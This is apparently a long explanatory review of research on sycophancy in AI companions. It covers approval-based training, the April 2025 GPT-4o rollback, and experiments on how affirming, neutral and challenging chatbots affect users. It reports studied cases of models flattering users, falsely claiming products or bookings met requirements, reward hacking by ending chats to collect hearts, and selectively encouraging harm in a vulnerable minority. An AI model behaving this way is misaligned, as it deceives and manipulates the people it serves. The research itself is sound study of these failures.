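| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The honest reply scores 0.2 higher on quality and 0.5 lower on approval, so the two replies' combined scores are equal when w = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or about 0.29. Training pushes the model towards honesty below that weight and towards flattery above it. A company that raised w from 0.2 to 0.4 to make its companion more responsive to users would therefore start training it to flatter them.

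The threshold also depends on how well the experts can spot a bad reply. If they see little wrong with the flattering one and give it 0.75 for quality, the threshold falls to about 0.09, and even a small weight on approval is enough to make that reply score higher. This is a bigger problem for personal advice than for arithmetic, because experts have no answer key for advice.

### Rating a reply before the consequences

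The person who is quitting might give "It takes guts to walk away" a thumbs-up tonight and run out of rent money in March, but the training data would contain only the thumbs-up.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used a simulated shop to test how much this delay matters. A chatbot could see each product's features and price, but the customer, played by another language model, had to ask the chatbot about them. The customer scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without a feature they needed, and up to 1, depending on price, for buying a suitable one. The researchers trained the chatbot on how satisfied customers were at the end of the chat.

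As training went on, satisfaction rose but the real value of the purchases fell below zero, so on average customers would have been better off buying nothing. The chatbot recommended two televisions to one customer who wanted 8K resolution, and claimed that both had it when neither did. When the researchers showed customers a simulated outcome before they gave their rating, the chatbot learned to admit that none of the televisions qualified, and the value of purchases rose above zero. Only the timing of the rating and the information behind it had changed, which is good evidence that early ratings caused the problem in this setting. A shop is simpler than a companion, though, because a customer can easily check a television's resolution afterwards.

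*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a related pattern in real ratings. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users, for example by undermining their own judgement, received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general. The comparison doesn't show that users liked these conversations because of that potential, but a company that trained on the ratings would still be rewarding them.

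### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic. In a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a much fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

According to the fuller account, the update combined several changes, including new ways of using people's feedback, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This would be like raising w in the example above, although OpenAI hasn't given the weights.

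OpenAI then put the model through its usual checks. The automated test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who test each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

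OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few testers' impressions. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. By OpenAI's own description, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users.

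The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The resulting article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure by April 2025. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to prolong conversations and validate users. According to the newspaper, OpenAI gave the performance figures priority over this objection.

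OpenAI puts less emphasis on return visits in its account. It says its A/B tests track "usage patterns", among other things, but attributes the launch to positive signals from users in general. A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI's account is compatible with the Times's, since a return visit could be one of those positive signals, but only the Times's sources say that return visits counted in HH's favour.

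The accounts also differ on the version that OpenAI restored, which OpenAI called more balanced. The Times reports that this version, from late March, was sycophantic too, and quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. If so, the thumbs signal that OpenAI added in April can't be the whole cause. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, and its account doesn't compare the update with and without that signal.

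*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of this kind at Meta. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a reply, though they do so for only about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts, and tested each on at least a million real prompts.

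| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Replies became more cheerful as training gave more weight to the hearts users put on messages. Users often put a heart on the last message of a friendly chat, so the model began to say goodbye more often and end chats early. The most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye at every turn. This is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a quirk of the reward. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

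The 28 percent gain amounts to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. Training on these rare reactions still changed the tone of the model's replies in general. The experiment is the best public evidence that approval from real users can pull a companion away from other goals. It is weaker evidence about agreement, which Han and colleagues didn't measure. They found that their reward model was bad at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so it would have done little to discourage agreement with a user's mistake.

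### Harmful replies for a few users

A company that checks average behaviour could miss a companion that treats a small group badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed in an early controlled experiment how approval training could produce one. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on ratings from simulated users in four settings:

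- In therapy-style chats, users wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- In advice chats, users were unsure about trying something risky, such as smoking, and gave better ratings later if they did it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
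- In political chats, users rewarded agreement. The model learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. At first every simulated user rewarded them, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting with only 2 percent of users rewarding harmful encouragement, and with background information hinting that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harm in that 2 percent and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do so when the background didn't describe the 2 percent as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them.

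The model trained with the 2 percent looked no worse than the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, so these tests didn't reveal the problem.

Williams and colleagues also tried two fixes. First, they mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the model was almost as harmful in the therapy chats, but it scored better on the benchmarks, so a developer might have wrongly concluded that the fix had worked. Second, they had another model remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking service, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but began talking users out of their trips, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. That is harder for a filter to catch, because a friend might well ask the same thing.

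The main limitation is that the researchers decided in advance which users would reward harm, so the experiment shows how such feedback affects training but not how many real people would give it. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that the 2 percent result makes the exact number less important, since the model learned to identify even a small minority of such users.

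Later and parallel work supports parts of the finding. The same team saw harmful behaviour emerge in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times the size of the original. Liang and colleagues' shop chatbot learned to deceive customers much as the booking assistant had, although those customers were simulated too. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made models better at convincing human evaluators that wrong answers were right. None of these studies tested whether training on real users' ratings leads a model to single out vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues considered such a test too costly and ethically difficult to run themselves.

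Targeting is more plausible for a companion than for a model trained on paid raters' choices. A model normally has no information about the paid rater who will score its reply, so it can only exploit weaknesses that most raters share. A companion's replies are rated by the same user who writes the messages, and those messages may reveal a great deal about that user.

### Does warmth bring agreement with it?

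Companions can become more sycophantic without any ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, which suggests that some of the sycophancy came from its original training text and example replies. Information about the user can increase sycophancy further. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph describing the user just before a question. This raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference.

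Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer using only friendlier example replies, without rewarding them for approval. These models were still about 40 percent more likely than the originals to affirm a user's false belief.

The warm models lost the most accuracy when users expressed sadness. Their error rate was about 7 percentage points higher than the originals' on plain questions, 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness, and 5.2 points higher when the user expressed admiration for the model. In one example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and says they think it is. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and tells them they're right. People often turn to companions when they are sad, so the average figure may understate the problem for these users.

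After warmth training, all the models except the smallest did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The models also refused harmful requests at similar rates, so the training didn't simply make them less capable. Shorter replies explained little of the drop in accuracy. When the researchers asked for warmth through a system prompt instead of training, accuracy also tended to fall, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

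Tone and stance can still be separated in a reply, even though training a model to change one also changed the other. Isley and colleagues' rewritten Reddit comments were warmer and nearly all kept their verdict, so a warm reply can disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and agreement go together in models because they often go together in people, who soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship. A model trained on human writing may therefore have learned that warm speakers tend to agree, and training it to sound warmer could strengthen both habits. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers haven't tested it directly, and the dispute over how much of the lost accuracy to blame on warmth applies to it too.

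A company's instructions can introduce the same confusion. Many developers now train models using an AI judge that scores replies against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views", and those for social harmony favoured avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small model on each set of criteria and, separately, on criteria favouring the opposite value. The original criteria produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, by 3 percentage points on average and by 6 for supportiveness.

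Those effects are modest, and the researchers had deliberately looked for values likely to produce them. When they picked 20 values at random, agreement rose for some and fell for others. Even so, a developer who asks for "supportive" replies without defining the word may get a judge that rewards agreement, and a model that learns to agree. A developer who wants a companion to be warm and still disagree would have to put disagreement into the criteria and the example replies. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest doing this by drawing on how skilled therapists talk to their clients, but leave open whether it would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

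## What do affirming and challenging companions do to the people who use them?

A companion's drift towards agreement would matter less if users gave that agreement little weight. To test whether they do, researchers randomly assign people to an AI that affirms them or to one that doesn't. In many of these experiments, affirmation changes people's judgements, usually by a modest amount. The measured size of the change depends a lot on what the researchers compare the affirming AI with.

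### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues, whose study in *Science* prompted Perry's defence of social friction, began by measuring how often chatbots take the user's side. They sent 11 models 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They said the Reddit posters were not in the wrong 51 percent of the time.

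The 49 percent figure is based only on replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. A typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, and its other replies were neutral or helped without comment. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that counting those other replies in different ways produced the same pattern. Models seem to side with users more than people do, but the exact percentage depends on the counting method.

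The team then ran three experiments, with a total of 2,405 people, to test how affirmation affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the author of one of four Reddit posts about a dispute. As before, readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. Each participant read one AI reply, which sided either with them or with the readers.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a dispute from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers wanted ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, such as leaving someone out or meddling in somebody else's business, and turned away about half of the volunteers because they had no conflict that matched closely enough. One version was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

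Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair things, for example by apologising. The table gives the affirmed group's average rating minus the criticised group's.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or machine-like reply (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
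| Own dispute, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the dispute was real, perhaps because people know far more about their own quarrels than about one described in a short post. Even so, one point on a seven-point scale is a substantial shift for a single chat. The ratings measured intentions, and the researchers didn't follow people to see who apologised. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that people in the imagined disputes wrote to the other person. Of those who had read criticism, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read affirmation.

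In the first experiment, half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine, but this difference in tone had no detectable effect on these judgements. The replies' stance did affect them, so a company probably couldn't fix the problem by making an affirming companion sound more formal.

People trusted a reply less when the researchers said an AI had written it, but the affirmation influenced them just as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a follow-up that recruited 2,800 people for the same kind of live chat, all with an affirming AI. Some saw a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI, some saw a warning that it was sycophantic, and some saw a warning that also described the harms of sycophancy. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

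One reason may be that people don't recognize affirmation as bias when they receive it. In the live chat, people rated the affirming AI's replies 9 percent higher in quality than the critical AI's, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. Both groups used words like "objective" and "fair" to describe their AI about equally often. The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, and such omissions are hard to notice.

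### What the affirming AI is compared with

The live-chat experiment compared people whom an AI had told they were right with people whom an AI had told they were wrong, so the one-point gap combines the effects of affirmation and criticism, and the experiment can't separate them. The affirmed group's average was roughly 5.2 and the criticised group's roughly 4.2. If people who had talked to nobody would have rated themselves 4.7, each version of the AI moved people by half a point. If they would have rated themselves 5.2, criticism produced the whole gap.

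The study also can't show whose judgement improved, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts and nobody outside the disputes had ruled on who was at fault. Some people may have been right before the critical AI made them less sure of themselves.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, explaining that people often read "neutral" replies as quietly affirming. The resignation letter is an example of this problem, because a reply that only does what the user asks can still accept the user's framing.

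Ibrahim and colleagues, a team that includes Cheng, built a neutral version anyway for their research on how sycophantic AI affects human relationships. They made three chatbots from the same GPT-4o model:

- The sycophantic version had a system prompt telling it to agree with users and support their views.
- The neutral version worked in two steps. The model wrote a reply without any instruction on stance, and a second pass removed whatever validating language was left, because models tend to affirm people even when nobody asks them to.
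- The challenging version used the neutral version's system prompt, plus a hidden exchange at the start in which a user appeared to ask the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic version didn't make people think worse of whoever they were in conflict with. Compared with people who talked to the neutral version, they blamed the other person no more and were no less inclined to consider that person's perspective.

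This is hard to reconcile with Cheng's results unless the choice of comparison matters, which it probably does. If criticism caused most of the difference in the live chat, comparing affirming with neutral AI should show a much smaller one. The gap would shrink further if some people took the neutral AI's silence as mild approval. The two teams also asked different questions. Cheng's asked people how right they had been and whether they would make amends, while Ibrahim's asked about blame and perspective. Someone can feel more justified in cancelling on a friend without blaming the friend any more than before. To settle this, researchers would need to test affirming, neutral and critical versions alongside a group with no AI, using the same kinds of quarrel and the same questions.

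Research on political opinions comes closer to that design. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, which Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans chatted briefly with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version that validated their views, some with a version that questioned them, and some with the ordinary model. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

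The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones made them less so. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports that the ordinary model had no effect on attitudes, so affirmation and challenge each seem to have an effect in politics. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They saw that chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased.

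The third experiment separated two parts of sycophancy by having some chatbots give facts that favoured one side and others only validate people or disagree with them. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the chat. This may help explain why affirmation didn't increase blame in Ibrahim's extra study, although nobody has tested that explanation directly. A chatbot discussing gun control can choose from many facts that suit the user, but one discussing a family quarrel has only the user's account.

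*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports the broadest comparison with using no AI. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary AI, chatted with a more sycophantic one, or decided alone. The ordinary AI offered 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they talked to it than if they decided alone.

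Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, but didn't push people further apart than having no AI did. Of the 249 specialist researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected AI advice to drive people apart. The most likely explanation is that slanted advice can still contain useful information. On questions with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary AI were more accurate.

Those results are reassuring about investment decisions but much less so about companions, which hear only one side of a quarrel. There is also some contrary evidence about ordinary chatbots. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule, a classic test of whether people look only for evidence that fits their first guess. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* cites the experiment as a sign that using AI may strengthen that habit.

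### Three weeks of conversations

Many people return to their AI companion for months, so a single chat is a poor model of how they use it. Friends and family might correct whatever an affirming AI gets wrong, but repeated affirmation might also change what users expect from them. Ibrahim and colleagues designed five studies, with 3,075 people in total, to look for this change in expectations.

First, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how much different kinds of support would matter to them, either from someone close or from an AI. They wanted much more emotional support (d = 0.77) and validation (d = 0.64) from someone close than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both.

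The sycophantic AI provided what people had said they wanted from their friends. Another 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version. Those who used the sycophantic version felt more understood and cared for (d = 0.54) and more validated, but they didn't find it more informative.

The next study, with 592 people, tested whether this affects how people approach a friend afterwards. Each participant named someone they would normally ask for advice, talked to one of the two AIs, and then imagined raising the same matter with that person. After the sycophantic AI, participants expected to need slightly more effort to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through (d = 0.26). The team measured only expectations, and a real conversation might have gone well.

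The fourth study was the three-week trial that compared all three versions with no AI. The researchers recruited people to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Those with an AI had 12 conversations of at least seven turns, choosing from 16 topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Here are the main differences between the sycophantic and neutral groups:

| Measure | Sycophantic compared with neutral | d |
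|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-life social contact | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility (readiness to accept one might be wrong) | No detectable difference | 0.01 |

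People who used the sycophantic AI felt more understood by it than the neutral group did by theirs, and the feeling grew over the three weeks even though the AI kept no memory of earlier chats. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to the people closest to them. The neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

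The sycophantic group's social satisfaction dropped even though they saw other people just as much and felt just as understood by them. The researchers think people had begun to compare their friends with an AI that seemed to understand them without any effort on their part. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap between how understood people felt by the AI and by other people accounted for about 41 percent of the difference in satisfaction. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the researchers didn't control how understood each person felt, so something else could have affected both the gap and the satisfaction.

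The 0.19-point difference in social satisfaction is a tentative result, partly because the team hadn't named social satisfaction as one of its four main outcomes in advance. Of those four, only the preference for human advisers detectably changed. Feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and how favourably people rated themselves did not. The comparison was also with a neutral AI, so the difference alone doesn't show whether affirmation made people less satisfied or neutral conversation made them more satisfied.

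The choice of topics probably made the effects larger than they would be in everyday use. The researchers picked situations in which the user had done, or was considering, something that may have been unwise, because uncritical affirmation could do the most harm there. Many real requests for support aren't like that, and agreeing with them does no harm. But months with a commercial companion that remembers its user might have a stronger effect than three weeks with one that starts afresh every time.

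The team also used an old model, running the trial in early 2026 with a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. A newer model might affirm people less often without instructions, but the researchers set each version's stance themselves, and there is no obvious reason why people would react differently to affirmation from a newer model. It is less clear whether the findings apply outside the United States, since all participants were American adults from an online panel and people in other countries may expect different things from their friends.

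People with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice weren't detectably more affected than others. If these groups really aren't more affected, the average doesn't hide a large harm to isolated people, and a company that looked only for users in obvious trouble would miss the effect.

### What the challenging AI achieved

People assigned to the challenging AI for three weeks liked their conversations less than people assigned to the sycophantic one. They felt less understood, found the AI less helpful, felt worse right after talking to it, and were less inclined to act on its advice. They were also less certain of their views, which is the clearest sign in the trial that challenge made people reconsider. Some extra doubt was probably healthy, given the topics.

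The sycophantic AI made individual conversations more pleasant and the challenging one made them less pleasant, but all three versions had similar effects on people's overall mood. Ibrahim and colleagues note that this is consistent with other trials of about the same length, including work on relationship-seeking AI, which presents itself as a social partner.

The trial doesn't show much about well-judged challenge, however. The model was instructed in the hidden exchange to find flaws in the user's reasoning in every conversation, whatever the user's state of mind. A therapist who only pointed out contradictions would probably get poor ratings too. This approach is closer to the confrontational counselling that problem drinkers resisted than to a companion that acknowledges a disappointment first and then asks a question.

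A gentler version didn't do much better with users, even on a newer model. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and stay respectful. They compared this "objective" version with the ordinary model and with mildly and extremely sycophantic versions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the ordinary model 59.6 percent and the extremely sycophantic one 8.7 percent.

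Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of the four versions. People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. It didn't change their opinions more often than the others, but it was more likely than the ordinary model to leave them less confident. With only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed moderate differences in how often people changed their minds.

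In a separate study, 198 people used the same four versions for feedback on emails they had written, including a complaint about a noisy neighbour. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used, so a company could not point to better emails to justify the lower ratings for honest feedback.

Other experiments suggest that people react to challenge in different ways. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people prepared for a discussion with others by talking to a chatbot. They trusted a chatbot that opposed their view less (4.56 on average) than one that reinforced it (5.17) or gave a balanced account (5.49), but some praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a chatbot questioned choices such as not voting. Some people felt guilty and uncomfortable without reflecting further, and others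 objected that it wasn't doing what they had asked. Several complained that it was rude or "snarky", so its tone may explain some of the resistance.

### Which version people choose

In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to each describe a personal situation and have a three-turn chat about it with each of three AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The AIs were labeled only as Models A, B and C and appeared in random order. Participants then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to, and 54.6 percent chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. The result didn't depend on the topic or on which AI people tried first.

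People who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said that its advice was the most objective. People seem to have noticed some of what each version offered, and most still preferred to feel understood. This affects how far companies can rely on users to choose their own settings.

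Rathje and colleagues likewise found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to them. But the preference seems to have a limit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people found the more sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in ratings between the ordinary model and either sycophantic version.

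The comparison probably explains this too. Ibrahim's neutral AI used a second pass to remove the validation that ordinary chatbots give without being told to, so people were choosing between a lot of affirmation and unusually little. In the other two experiments, the alternative to extra sycophancy was a model that already agreed with people much of the time. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the ordinary model endorsed users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time on one benchmark, compared with 54.8 percent for the objective version. A company that starts with a model like that would probably gain little approval by making it more sycophantic, but may well lose some by making it less so.

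## Does a companion that people enjoy leave them better off?

When people could choose between three companions, more than half picked the one that agreed with them. This isn't good evidence that it served them best, because people often don't choose what is good for them. Someone may talk to a companion until two in the morning, enjoy most of the messages, and wish the next day that they had gone to bed at eleven.

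Even a company that wants the best for its users can misread an evening like that, because it sees what people do and has to guess what they want.

### When a longer session is a worse one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because a guest has eaten nearly all of them. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping somebody will take the bowl away. If the bowl held salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

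They turn this idea into a mathematical model of a person scrolling through posts or videos. It also fits a companion, if each exchange of messages counts as one item. The person has an impulsive side, which reacts only to the latest exchange, and a reflective side, which cares about how the whole evening goes. The model treats the reflective side's preferences as what the person really wants, which makes them much like considered goals. It has four quantities:

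- v is the average value of an exchange to the reflective side, for as long as that side still wants to talk.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could do with the time, such as sleeping.
- q is the probability, after each exchange, that the reflective side wants another one.
- p is the probability that an exchange appeals to the impulsive side. When it does, the person carries on without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

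While the reflective side still wants to talk, the person gains v − W from each exchange. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) exchanges on average. Once the reflective side has had enough, impulse can still keep the person talking for another p/(1 − p) exchanges on average, and each of these costs W and brings nothing in return. So

average length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

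If the benefit would be negative, the person doesn't open the app at all, and both numbers are zero.

Suppose that W is 1, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, and that the company can change only p.

| p | Average length (exchanges) | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

As p rises from 0 to 0.7, sessions get 47 percent longer and the benefit almost disappears. Sessions are longest, at 7.5 exchanges, when p is about 0.71, and the benefit is then exactly zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the benefit is always zero when sessions are longest, whatever the other numbers are, as long as the content is worth the person's time to begin with. If the company pushes p any higher, the person gives up the app. This would surprise a company whose figures had been improving until then. A companion that pleads with people who try to leave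 would also raise p.

A company can also lengthen sessions by making the companion more worth talking to. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.8 to about 0.86, the average session again lasts 7.3 exchanges, but the benefit is 3.67 instead of 0.17. A company that looked only at session length couldn't tell these two cases apart.

Moreishness can be good for people, because a joke can keep someone talking and also cheer them up. Suppose v rises linearly with p. The benefit then grows from 2.5 to a peak of about 4.0 when p is 0.55, and falls to zero when p is 0.87, where sessions are nearly twice as long as at the peak. Some moreishness helps the person in this example, but a company that tunes for session length will go far past the point where it helps.

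The model shows how engagement and wellbeing can diverge, but not how often they do. It assumes that people can predict how much a session will benefit them. It also keeps p constant however often someone uses the app, whereas in models of addiction, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, past use changes what a person gets from later use. Researchers have to follow people over time to find out whether companions have that sort of effect.

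### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran two experiments with a total of 3,534 UK adults, varying how strongly an AI presented itself as a social partner. A relationship-seeking version might joke, claim to have feelings and experiences, confide in the user, or act invested in the relationship. A relationship-avoiding version was cold and formal.

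The researchers controlled this with a steering vector. While a language model writes, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, its activations, and passes them through dozens of layers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer to turn a trait up or down:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

The value of λ sets how strongly the vector is applied. At λ = 1 the AI was strongly relationship-seeking, at λ = −1 it was strongly relationship-avoiding, and at λ = 0 it was the ordinary model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. To find the vector, the team built about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding reply. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding ones more likely.

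A system prompt would have been simpler than steering, but users can override it. When a simulated user asked the AI to behave differently, for example to act more like a tool, prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main experiment, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly gave each of them one of five doses between −1 and 1. They also randomized whether each person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations. In the other experiment, 1,506 people had only one conversation and answered questions a month later. The results below compare people given either positive dose with people given either negative dose.

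After one conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the formal ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and warmed to the formal ones. They never found the relationship-seeking versions clearly more helpful. A company that tested both kinds for a single day would have overestimated the friendlier kind's lasting advantage in engagement almost threefold. Kirk and colleagues note that the ratings companies use for training have the same weakness, since they usually come from single conversations.

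People became more attached to the AI even as it appealed to them less. Each Friday, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. Those with a relationship-seeking AI were about 6 points sadder on average, and their sadness rose faster over the month. Much of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret at an ending. People also felt less and less understood by the AI over the month. Even so, those with a relationship-seeking version ended the month about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and they saw their AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, by about 14 points.

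The researchers also measured what people did by giving them the chance to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44 percent took it. Goodbyes were most common at a moderate dose, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so the average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions was too small to be clear.

Moderate doses generally had the strongest effects. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5, and the full dose put people off. Kirk and colleagues ran the same test prompts on 100 models from 2023 to 2025. The typical 2025 model behaved like theirs at λ = 0.28, and newer models tended to be more relationship-seeking. If that trend has continued, ordinary assistants have been moving towards the dose that creates the most attachment.

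The relationship-seeking versions made no detectable difference to people's emotional or social health, which the team scored by combining standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. The experiment was large enough that it is unlikely to have missed a benefit, since the estimate for emotional health was zero, give or take 0.05 standard deviations. People did feel slightly better straight after talking to a relationship-seeking AI, but this effect shrank over the month.

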